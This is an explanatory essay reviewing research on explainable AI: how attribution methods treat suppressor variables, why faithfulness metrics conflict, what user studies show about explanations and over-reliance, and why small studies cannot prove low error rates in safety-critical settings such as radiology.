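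The best weighted sum still gives X2 a large weight. It is about 0.70 × X1 − 0.71 × X2, and the model answers +1 if the result is positive. The model subtracts X2 because X2 indicates how much of X1 is noise. Suppose the true class is +1, but noise of −1.2 has pushed X1 down to −0.2, and X2 is −0.9. Based on X1 alone, the answer would be −1. The weighted sum is −0.14 + 0.64 = 0.50, so the model correctly answers +1.

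An input like X2 is called a suppressor variable. It contains no information about the target by itself, but it helps the model remove noise from another input. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need the patient's age to interpret the reading. Lighting in photographs can also be a suppressor variable.

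In Example A, the full model is right in about 97 per cent of cases, and setting X2 to zero lowers this to about 87 per cent. A test that looks for such a drop will confirm that X2 is important and count an explanation that gives X2 zero as mistaken. Retraining without X2 doesn't help, because the best model using only X1 also reaches about 87 per cent, so ROAR would show the same loss. The deletion test does correctly rank X1 above X2, since removing X1 cuts accuracy to 50 per cent, whereas the weights would put X2 slightly ahead.

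Haufe and colleagues judge explanations by a different standard, the statistical association property. A feature-attribution method has this property if it gives importance only to features statistically associated with the target, meaning that each feature alone carries some information about the right answer. X2 has no such association, so a method that gives it any importance violates the property.

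Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived mathematically how common methods treat Example A. SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients, counterfactual explanations, plain gradients and permutation importance all involve X2. Permutation importance shuffles an input's values across cases and measures the loss of accuracy. In the case above, the usual form of SHAP gives −0.14 to X1 and +0.64 to X2. A reader would conclude that X1 counted against the right answer and that X2, which is pure noise, supplied all the evidence for it.

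A few methods give X2 a score of exactly zero. One of them, Pattern, measures the covariance between each input and the model's output. For X2, the two terms of this covariance are +0.36 and −0.36, which cancel. The methods that succeed use the statistics of the training data, including correlations between inputs, while most of those that fail use only the model or treat the inputs as independent.

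The proofs cover a linear model with two inputs. Wilming and colleagues do not expect real suppressors to be completely unrelated to the target. If X2 carried a little information about the target, it would be unclear how much importance it should receive. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier simulation study, found the same fault in many methods, but reports that the effect in practice is hard to estimate and may differ between fields. Example A proves that an explanation can have a high faithfulness score and still be seriously misleading, but it doesn't show how often that happens in hospitals.

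### Which question did the user ask?

One could reply that the model does use X2, because its output changes when X2 changes and its accuracy falls by ten percentage points without X2. If faithfulness means reflecting what the model computes, an explanation that credits X2 is faithful, and one that doesn't mention X2 omits part of that computation.

Haufe and colleagues accept much of this. They write that most attribution methods aim to identify the features a model uses, and they criticize these methods for not showing how or why it uses them. They also question what "using" a feature means. In their Example B, X1 equals the target minus X2, and the model adds X1 and X2, which gives the target exactly. Suppose the target is 1 and X2 is 3, so X1 is −2. If X2 had been 5, X1 would have been −4, and the sum would still have been 1. But if a program changes only the recorded value of X2 to 5,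 X1 stays at −2 and the sum becomes 3. The model's formula depends on X2, although in real data its output never varies with X2.

The dispute is therefore about what the user wants to know. An ordinary attribution gives a useful warning to an engineer who hopes to save money by removing a sensor, because the model will get worse without X2. An auditor who finds that a hiring model puts weight on an applicant's sex needs to know whether the model treats sex as evidence about the quality of someone's work or uses it to remove a difference between men and women from another input. The attribution could be the same in both cases.

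A doctor reading a heat map is closer to the auditor's position. An X-ray network might compare the darkness beside the lung with the film's overall exposure, which it estimates from the shoulder. The exposure isn't evidence for or against a pneumothorax, but a faithful map still highlights the shoulder. A doctor who takes the highlight for a sign of disease may reject a correct finding because the shoulder is normal, or start looking for disease in the wrong place. She also can't tell this map from one that highlights the shoulder because the network relies on lettering a scanner prints there, which would be a good reason to distrust the software. A similar mistake can occur with a model that uses blood pressure. If the explanation lists old age as lowering a patient's risk score, the doctor may conclude that age protects against the disease, when the model only used age to interpret the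 blood pressure reading.

None of these mistakes would lower the map's faithfulness score. The reply is right about the engineer, but the doctor still can't use the score as evidence, because the doctor needs to know what role the highlighted area plays. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to define the user's question formally before they design a method to answer it.

### Different scores, different winners

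Faithfulness scores can conflict even when everyone agrees that they should measure what the model uses. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines definitions of faithfulness that rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose that removing input a lowers a model's score by 11 points and removing input b lowers it by 10. One explanation gives attributions of 90 to a and 10 to b, and another gives 10 to a and 11 to b. The first does better on the deletion test, which depends only on how an explanation ranks the inputs. The second does better on infidelity, a metric that compares the attributions with the actual changes in the model's score.

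Some scores are also too easy to achieve. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that one metric measures completeness only in the narrow sense of whether the attributions add up to the total. Methods that force them to add up pass automatically, even if they divide the total badly among the features.

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared such metrics with how well people could use heat maps to judge a classifier. Each of the 166 participants, most of them graduates in information or communication technology, saw maps from one of three methods. Grad-CAM highlights broad areas, LIME marks separate sections, and Guided Backpropagation mostly picks out edges. For each of twelve kinds of object, participants saw three photographs with their maps and estimated what percentage of photographs of that kind the classifier gets right.

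| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Average error in people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.90 | 0.13 | 18.1 points |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.85 | 0.07 | 20.3 points |
| LIME | 0.87 | 0.13 | 21.3 points |

Guided Backpropagation came first in the deletion test and last in the insertion test. It scored best on four of the study's seven metrics, but people made better estimates with Grad-CAM. Participants reported about the same trust and satisfaction with all three methods, so those ratings would not have revealed the difference. In the 2021 ROAR experiment with smoothed Guided Backpropagation maps, networks kept their accuracy until ROAR had removed 70 per cent of the pixels. This suggests that the method's top-ranked pixels mattered little, although that experiment used different images.

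Kares and colleagues also checked whether, within each group, the maps with better scores led to better estimates. Better deletion scores went with better estimates for Guided Backpropagation and LIME, but better insertion scores went with worse estimates for LIME, and the same was true of several other metrics in at least one group. With only twelve kinds of object and one classifier, a few unusual cases could have produced some of these links. Still, the results don't support the idea that a computed score could replace a test with people.

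A larger experiment reached a similar conclusion. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) recruited 1,150 people online and measured simulatability for six explanation methods across three tasks. Participants studied images with the model's answers and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted the model's answers for new images without maps, so that they could not read the answer off a map.

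In one task, the model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. Participants who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted about 82 per cent of its answers, compared with 62 per cent for those who had seen no maps. Three other methods helped significantly with a task about leaves. In the last task, a network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and no method helped. A control group saw maps that highlighted visually striking areas without reference to the model. This group did slightly worse than the group without maps on two of the three tasks, so the successful maps did more than hold people's attention.

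Colin and colleagues then compared each method's usefulness with its deletion score. They found a weak, possibly negative relationship. In the two tasks where heat maps helped, some of the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. Six methods provide only weak evidence of a negative relationship, but if deletion scores reliably predicted usefulness, the relationship should have been positive.

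The deletion test may still measure faithfulness, because a heat map can correctly show that the network relied on a fox's ears and still leave people guessing whether their shape, size or colour mattered. Colin and colleagues favour this explanation. They found that heat maps helped less when, by their estimate, the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. If they are right, a more faithful heat map would not have solved the fox problem, because people also needed to know which features of the highlighted region the network used.

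### What an evaluation card can and cannot fix

Gipiškis and Kurasova propose to reduce the confusion with an XAI Evaluation Card, a form that researchers would complete whenever they introduce a metric. On the card, researchers would state the property the metric is meant to measure, the kinds of model and data it suits, and all its assumptions, for example that features are independent or that missing pixels can be filled in meaningfully. They would also report how stable and sensitive the scores are, and whether code is available.

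Two of the card's fields are for information that researchers seldom volunteer. Under "gaming risk", they explain how a method could score well without giving better explanations. Under "known failure cases", they list the conditions in which the metric gives misleading scores. The rest of the card covers related metrics, what to do when their results conflict, and when not to use the metric.

Gipiškis and Kurasova complete a card for the deletion test as an example. They note that a method could game the test by selecting pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural, so that the model loses confidence for the wrong reason. The test is also known to fail when features are correlated, because the model may use remaining pixels that carry the same information as the removed ones, which gives a good explanation a bad score. If deletion and insertion disagree, they recommend deletion for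 a safety audit that must find the features a model needs. Under that rule, Guided Backpropagation would have ranked above Grad-CAM in the study by Kares and colleagues, although people estimated the classifier's accuracy better with Grad-CAM.

The example also mistakenly treats a high deletion score as good, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues count a low one as good. The template has no field for stating which direction is better, though one would be easy to add. Other weaknesses are more serious. The researchers who describe how a metric could be gamed also want others to adopt it. And because the card accompanies the paper that introduces a metric, it would not stop a later developer from trying eleven fills and publishing the most favorable result.

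Gipiškis and Kurasova acknowledge that the card does not settle which properties explanations should have, or reconcile the different names researchers use for them. A card for the deletion test could also warn that the test may give high scores to explanations that highlight suppressor variables, which are inputs that carry no information about the disease. But a hospital would still have to study its own X-ray data to find out whether the highlighted shoulder is such an input.

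## What have user studies found?

In experiments by Kares and colleagues and by Colin and colleagues, faithfulness scores did not reliably predict how much a heat map helped people. Researchers have to test an explanation on people to learn how much it helps, and few do. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a database of scientific literature and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. Suh and colleagues read those and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the 18,254, had tested an explanation on people.

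The true share must be higher, because nobody read the other 18,001 papers and the search terms were incomplete. The search paired "human" and "user" with words such as "test", "trial" and "interview", but not with "study", so it would have missed a paper whose abstract mentions only a "user study". Moshkovitz and colleagues found a share of 11 per cent at three machine-learning conferences, and Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers in which about one in five had involved users. Even so, most researchers who propose an explanation method do not test it with users.

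Many of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and others relied on two or three experts, or on college students instead of the pilots or doctors who would use the system. Some researchers only asked participants whether an output was explainable, yes or no. Others compared their explanation with an obviously worse one that contained grammatical errors.

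### Four outcomes

User studies measure four things. With the X-ray software, researchers could ask doctors whether they like the heat maps and trust the program, which measures satisfaction and trust. They could ask doctors to guess what the program will report, which measures simulatability. They could quiz students on what the maps taught them, which measures performance on a substitute task. Or they could count how often doctors reach the right diagnosis with the program's help, which measures the quality of the real decision.

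A hospital cares most about the diagnosis. Measuring decisions also lets researchers detect over-reliance, which means following an AI system's output when it is wrong. To detect it, they have to report results separately for right and wrong outputs, because an explanation that makes people follow the system more often can help when the output is right and do harm when it is wrong.

Many experiments fall between a substitute task and a real decision. Participants make the final choice with an AI system's help, and researchers check that choice against a known answer, but the participants are online workers and only a small payment depends on the result.

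### Satisfaction and trust

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested whether people rate useful explanations higher than empty ones. Online workers practised chess puzzles with a program that recommended moves. One group saw no explanations, another saw empty ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third saw useful ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved new puzzles without help.

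People who had seen useful explanations scored better on the new puzzles than those who had seen empty ones. But the three groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction, meaning chance could easily have produced the differences between them. Shymanski and colleagues had expected any explanation to please people more than none. They claim in their abstract to have demonstrated this, but their data did not show it. The study was small. Of the 108 people who started, only 70 produced test results that the researchers kept, so the study could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

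Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) repeated the comparison with 189 people in *Beyond Satisfaction*. Participants had to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. An empty explanation said that filing at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run. A useful one said that this person would live a long time and should file later to get higher monthly payments. On a test without help, the average error was 2.5 years after useful explanations, 2.9 years after none and 3.1 years after empty ones. The difference between useful and empty explanations was significant. Compared with no explanations, useful ones led to clearly higher bonuses for accuracy, but not to clearly smaller errors.

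This time the researchers tested directly whether the ratings were equal, which is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference. Satisfaction with the program was the same, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, for people who had seen empty explanations and people who had seen useful ones. Neither group was significantly more satisfied with the practice session than people who had seen no explanations. Participants who did well on the test tended to rate the practice highly regardless of group, so the ratings may partly have measured how well people thought they had done.

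The researchers wrote all these explanations themselves to teach the rules of a task, so the results are not evidence about whether SHAP or a heat map is faithful. They do show that a satisfaction survey can fail to detect an explanation with no content.

Trust ratings can lead developers to choose misleading explanations over truthful ones. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani on a biased model. Participants trusted the model almost ten times as much when they saw misleading explanations as when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias.

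### Predicting the AI and deciding with it

Buçinca and colleagues then tested whether studies that ask people to predict a model's output give the same results as studies of decisions. Both of their online experiments used the same 24 photographs of plates of food and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. The AI was correct for 75% of the plates. In one half of the session, the explanations showed participants four other plates that the AI considered similar, and in the other half they listed the ingredients it had recognised.

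In the prediction experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and the explanation, and guessed what the AI would answer. In the decision experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no help, 19 saw the AI's recommendation alone, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
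| Share who preferred it after predicting | 62% | 38% |
| Share who preferred it after deciding | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

In the prediction experiment, the two kinds of explanation worked equally well, and people preferred the similar plates. In the decision experiment, people preferred the lists of ingredients, but they followed the AI's wrong recommendations 52 per cent of the time with the lists, compared with 37 per cent with the similar plates. The prediction experiment alone would not have revealed this difference. Overall decision accuracy did not reveal it either, because the two kinds of explanation differed little when the AI was right.

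Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but they can ignore it when judging a plate of food. Participants in the prediction experiment found the lists more demanding. People who could skip that work may have accepted the recommendation and taken the detailed list as a sign that the AI was competent. A third study fits this account. When 11 people made the same decisions while saying their thoughts aloud, eight preferred the similar plates, as in the prediction experiment. The researchers think that talking made them pay more attention to the explanations. If so, asking users to think aloud, a common way of observing them, also changes how they behave.

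The results of the decision experiment also favoured explanations. Participants were right 46 per cent of the time without help, 68 per cent with recommendations alone and 74 per cent with both recommendations and explanations. However, a participant who copied every recommendation would have scored 75 per cent. The evidence that adding explanations improved accuracy is also weaker than the reported statistics suggest. The test appears to have treated 2,016 answers as independent, although they came from only 84 people, 19 of whom had seen no explanations. The researchers do say, though, that they repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

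### Can explanations help people beat the AI?

Much of the early evidence for explanations has this problem. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) looked at earlier experiments in which explanations had improved people's decisions, and found that the AI would usually have done better by itself. In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent of the time with help, while the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. When the AI is so much better than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often will improve their accuracy, even an uninformative explanation.

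Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers, with about 100 in each condition. Some participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, on sets of 50 reviews where the AI was right 84 per cent of the time. Others answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, on which the AI was right 65 per cent of the time. The researchers offered a bonus for high accuracy, and on the review tasks, copying the AI was not enough to earn it.

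One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, for example 62.7 per cent. The remaining groups also saw explanations. For reviews, the explanations highlighted the words LIME had identified as important, either for the recommended answer only or for both answers. For the LSAT, they were short arguments based on a preparation book.

On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time. With the AI's recommendation and confidence figure, they were right 89 per cent of the time, better than either people or the AI alone. When the researchers added highlights for the recommended answer, accuracy was 88 per cent. On the other two tasks, people with the AI's help also did better than either people or the AI alone, and explanations again added no significant improvement. The comparison with a confidence figure matters because a hospital could display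 one without any explanation method. An explanation could have raised accuracy only if it contained relevant information that the recommendation and confidence figure left out, and the experiment did not measure whether the explanations contained such information.

For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the review tasks, replacing LIME's highlights with passages that one of the researchers had picked by hand did not significantly improve accuracy. The researchers also tried adaptive explanations, which showed the case for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those cases, but did not become significantly more accurate overall. People's satisfaction again did not match their accuracy. On beer reviews, 70 per cent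 of people with the hand-picked adaptive explanations rated the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence.

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, had found a similar result with 300 people. Participants guessed either whether someone earned a high income or whether a criminal defendant had reoffended. Each explanation was a short rule stating conditions sufficient for the AI's prediction. Seeing the AI's predictions made people more accurate on income but not on reoffending, and adding the rules did not significantly improve accuracy on either task. Of the 200 people who had the AI's help, 14 did better than the AI, and ten of those had seen predictions about reoffending without explanations.

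### Written explanations and persuasion

A language model can write a fluent argument for its answer, which most people find easier to follow than a heat map or a list of weights. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether such arguments improve decisions. They recruited 320 people online and divided them into eight groups of 40. Four groups judged whether a person had a high income, and the other four judged whether a school student would pass a course. For each task, one group saw only the prediction of OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The other three also saw an explanation, which was neutral for one group, somewhat persuasive for another and extremely persuasive for the third. The text appeared word by word so that people would read it. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned the right answer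 after each one.

The explanations did not reliably change accuracy. The p-value was 0.44, so if explanations made no difference, chance would still produce gaps at least this large 44 per cent of the time. With 80 people for each kind of explanation, the experiment could have missed a small effect. People did follow the predictions more often when they saw explanations (p = 0.03). The researchers expected reliance to rise with persuasiveness, but only the neutral explanations clearly increased it compared with showing the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive texts used exaggerated language, which may have put people off.

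In a follow-up analysis, the researchers found that people followed the AI's wrong predictions more often when they saw explanations, and that this increase was at least as large as the increase for right predictions. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result, but it would explain how people could follow the AI more without becoming more accurate.

Explanations can lead people to accept more of an AI's mistakes without changing how many correct decisions they make overall. Suppose, as an invented example, that the AI is right on 70 cases out of 100. Without explanations, people follow 80 per cent of its right predictions and half of its wrong ones, so they make 56 + 15 = 71 correct decisions. With explanations, they follow 84 per cent of the right predictions and 60 per cent of the wrong ones, so they make about 59 + 12 = 71 correct decisions, but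 they now accept 18 of the AI's 30 mistakes instead of 15. If its mistakes are the dangerous cases, the explanations have made things worse, and a study that reported only accuracy would not show this.

GPT-4o was already out of date when the researchers finished collecting data. They generated explanations with newer models and found the texts similar. They do not expect very different results, but they have not tested the newer explanations on people.

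### Doctors and heat maps

The few studies with doctors have not produced clearly better results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 literature review, found a low risk of bias in only eight of the studies it covered. One of the eight was a survey in which 97 clinicians from several specialties rated Grad-CAM heat maps highly for understandability and trust, but it did not measure their diagnoses.

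In another experiment, 35 neurosurgeons graded 25 brain scans. Alone, they were right 82.5 per cent of the time. Seeing the AI's prediction raised this significantly, to 87.7 per cent. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant improvement. If every surgeon graded every scan, the last gain amounts to about seven of 875 readings. The surgeons saw the heat map last, so even this gain could have come from looking at the scans again. Nearly all the benefit came from the prediction. The study of intensive-care physicians and pneumothorax did not separate the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation.

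### Results across many experiments

The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers. An effect size is one measured difference between two conditions, so a single experiment can produce several.

To combine measures such as accuracy and error, Vaccaro and colleagues divided each difference by how much individual results vary. If doctors' accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points around the average, an effect of 0.5 means a gain of five points. On average, people with an AI system did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

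Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to either result, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations. It mattered more whether the person or the AI was better at the task. They describe a set of experiments in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on two different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI's help, which was still less than the AI scored by itself. On photographs of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI's help. The researchers hypothesise that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI.

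In an update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI. The update covers 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes, almost none of them from the earlier set. As before, people with AI generally did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone (0.35). Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, so the second figure is based on less than a tenth of the data. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, and warn that the agents may have misread some experiments.

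This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because people can improve on their own performance by following a better AI more often, without getting better at noticing its mistakes, as the experiments with fake reviews showed. Vaccaro and colleagues also describe the analysis as exploratory. Experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in task, participants or AI system, and a meta-analysis can't easily separate these influences from the effect of the explanations. An experiment that randomly assigns people to see explanations or not is better evidence of whether explanations themselves improve decisions.

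### When explanations reduced over-reliance

Explanations did help people resist wrong recommendations in one part of the study by Bansal and colleagues. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw highlighted words were about five percentage points more accurate than people who saw only the AI's confidence. The AI was equally accurate on book and beer reviews, but people working alone correctly judged most of the book reviews it got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less. Participants also reported ignoring the AI most often on this task. The researchers did not vary how obvious the mistakes were, so other differences between the tasks could have played a part.

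Something similar may explain why the pictures of similar plates led to less over-reliance than the lists of ingredients. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. A participant who saw four plates of fries beside a photograph of churros could spot the mistake without knowing how much fat either contains. The lists could also reveal mistakes, as when the AI took apples and beets for avocado and bacon, but people had to read each item and look for it on the plate. This comparison was between two kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show that similar plates are better than no explanation.

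The effect of explanations may also depend on whether people learn if their decisions were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis to compare studies with and without this feedback. Explanations were associated with better results than the person or the AI could achieve alone when participants got feedback, and with worse results when they did not. The authors argue that people need feedback to learn when an AI system is reliable, but they call for experiments that vary it directly.

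Feedback does not seem to be enough to make explanations improve accuracy. In separate experiments by Bansal et al., Alufaisan et al. and Marusich et al., participants learned the right answer, or whether they had been right, after each decision, but explanations still did not improve their accuracy significantly. In Bansal's study, people given explanations beat both the AI and people working alone, as the reanalysis would predict, but so did people given feedback without explanations. The AI in all three studies was wrong on about one case in six or more, so participants had far more practice with its mistakes than users of a system that rarely fails.

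Other changes to how people work with an AI system may help as much as an explanation. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people performed best when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. Marusich and colleagues found in earlier work that information about an AI's uncertainty improved decisions compared with its prediction alone. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson, in which some measures reduced over-reliance on a language model but made people take longer to decide.

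The positive results suggest that an explanation is most likely to prevent over-reliance if checking it takes less skill and effort than solving the problem without it. A doctor can check the label "chest drain" on an X-ray at a glance. If a heat map highlights the edge of the lung instead, she still has to decide whether the dark rim there is air, as she would without the map.

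## Why is a successful user study not enough for a safety-critical task?

Suppose that in a carefully run study, doctors who see the label "chest drain" overrule the X-ray software every time it is wrong, whereas doctors without the label follow many of its mistakes. The hospital can conclude that such labels make the software safe to use only if the study was large enough to reveal rare failures and doctors on the ward behave as they did in the study.

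### How much a perfect record proves

If people fail each trial independently with probability p, their chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no failures occur, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 trials without a failure, the true rate could therefore still be 3 per cent.

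An experiment as large as the one by Marusich and colleagues, in which 320 people made 20 decisions each, has 6,400 trials. If nobody failed in any of them, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.05 per cent. But that figure includes all the trials in which the AI was right. If the AI is wrong in 1 per cent of trials, people have a mistake to catch in only 64 of them. Even if they caught all 64, the upper bound on the rate at which they miss mistakes would be nearly 5 per cent, and if they missed one, it would be about 7 per cent. To show that people miss fewer than one mistake in 1,000, researchers would need them to catch 3,000 mistakes without missing any, which at this error rate would take 300,000 trials.

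The overall rate, which the hospital might say is what patients care about, is again 0.05 per cent (5 per cent of 1 per cent), but only while the software stays as accurate as it was in the study. If a new scanner makes the software wrong in 10 per cent of cases, doctors who miss 5 per cent of its mistakes will let through ten times as many.

The formula also assumes independent trials. If researchers show the same mistake to 64 doctors, they learn a lot about that mistake but very little about others. All 64 might recognise a chest drain but miss a case in which the software reacted to a skin fold.

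### The comparison with aviation

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone tested explanations. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) notes that some safety-critical systems were required to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the same arithmetic, a test could support that figure only after three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 340 years for a thousand copies.

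That requirement had earlier prompted Littlewood and Strigini (1993) to write *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, in which they observed that developers of software for the most critical roles usually do not rigorously demonstrate that their software is dependable enough. The same year, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at the level life-critical software needs. They also found that models predicting how reliability grows as programmers fix faults do not remove the need for excessive testing.

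Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about fault-tolerant software, in which separately written programs do the same job so that one can make up for another's failure. This works only if the programs fail independently. A hospital cannot assume that software which misses 5 per cent of cases and a doctor who misses 10 per cent will together miss only 0.5 per cent, because that calculation also requires independent failures. Both may miss the same faint pneumothorax, and a doctor who has already seen the software's finding and a persuasive explanation is no longer an independent check.

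Statistical testing is still useful. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. A hospital also needs much less evidence to show that one way of reading X-rays is better than another. If doctors miss 30 per cent of cases without an explanation and 20 per cent with one, a study with several hundred cases in each group would probably detect the difference. The number of cases needed becomes a serious obstacle when the hospital relies on doctors and the AI's explanations to stop almost every dangerous mistake.

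### Rare mistakes are easier to miss

Researchers can observe more AI mistakes by making the AI wrong more often. If it erred in only 1 per cent of cases, about four out of five participants in a 20-case session would never see a mistake. In the experiment with plates of food, the AI was wrong a quarter of the time. But people search differently for common things than for rare ones.

The best evidence from a working clinic concerns cancers rather than AI mistakes. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms with invented patient names, half of them showing a cancer, to the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service. They spread the cases over nine months, so the share of women with cancer rose only from about 0.3 per cent to 1 per cent. None of the 14 radiologists reported noticing a planted case. Nine months after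 the last planted case, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 per cent of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. Radiologists raised false alarms on fewer healthy women in the clinic (20 per cent, compared with 27 per cent in the laboratory), though chance could explain that difference.

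The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways, so the study cannot prove that rarity caused the extra misses. Evans and colleagues think lack of motivation is an unlikely cause, because the radiologists in the clinic believed they were examining real patients. The effect also appears in controlled experiments. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as many targets when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent.

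Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets are rare. Rarity substantially raised people's criterion, which is how much evidence they require before they report a target. It had no reliable effect on their sensitivity, which is how well they can distinguish a target from everything else. Professional screeners did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average may be smaller than the published one.

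However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports that rare lesions did not increase misses even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. They warn that laboratories that give constant feedback may exaggerate the effect compared with workplaces that give little.

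Looking for a flaw in an AI system's output resembles looking for a rare tumour, but none of these studies directly measured how well people find such flaws. The closest evidence comes from research on automated diagnosis. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that people depend on automation more as it becomes more reliable, although still less than its reliability warrants. We can reasonably expect doctors to check an explanation less critically when the last 99 findings were right. A study in which the AI makes frequent mistakes therefore probably overstates the share that doctors would catch when mistakes are rare, but nobody can yet calculate by how much.

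Telling people to be careful is unlikely to stop them from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that increased detection of rare targets was mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

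Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely plant known cases to check the quality of their screening. A hospital could adapt this to explanations by planting wrong AI findings, as long as it kept them from affecting patients' care. This would test doctors under working conditions, but it would be slow. Evans and colleagues took nine months to plant 50 mammograms with cancer, because a faster pace would have made cancer noticeably more common. If a hospital planted 50 wrong AI findings and its doctors caught them all, the upper bound on their miss rate would still be 6 per cent.

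### Who takes part, and for how long

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková et al., 2025) examined 82 studies that tested explanations from working AI models on people. In 75 of them, the participants had formal medical knowledge, which is better than relying on online workers. But the review excluded studies whose participants lacked relevant knowledge, and it counted medical students as having formal medical knowledge. In 56 studies, some participants had practical experience in the field.

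The average study in the review had 34.5 participants. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 or fewer. If 16 doctors each judged 20 cases and the software was wrong in 1 per cent of them, the study would contain about three mistakes. In the review's list, 29 studies measured trust and 23 measured how well people did the task with the system's help, but only two measured reliance, meaning people's willingness to hand control of the task to the machine.

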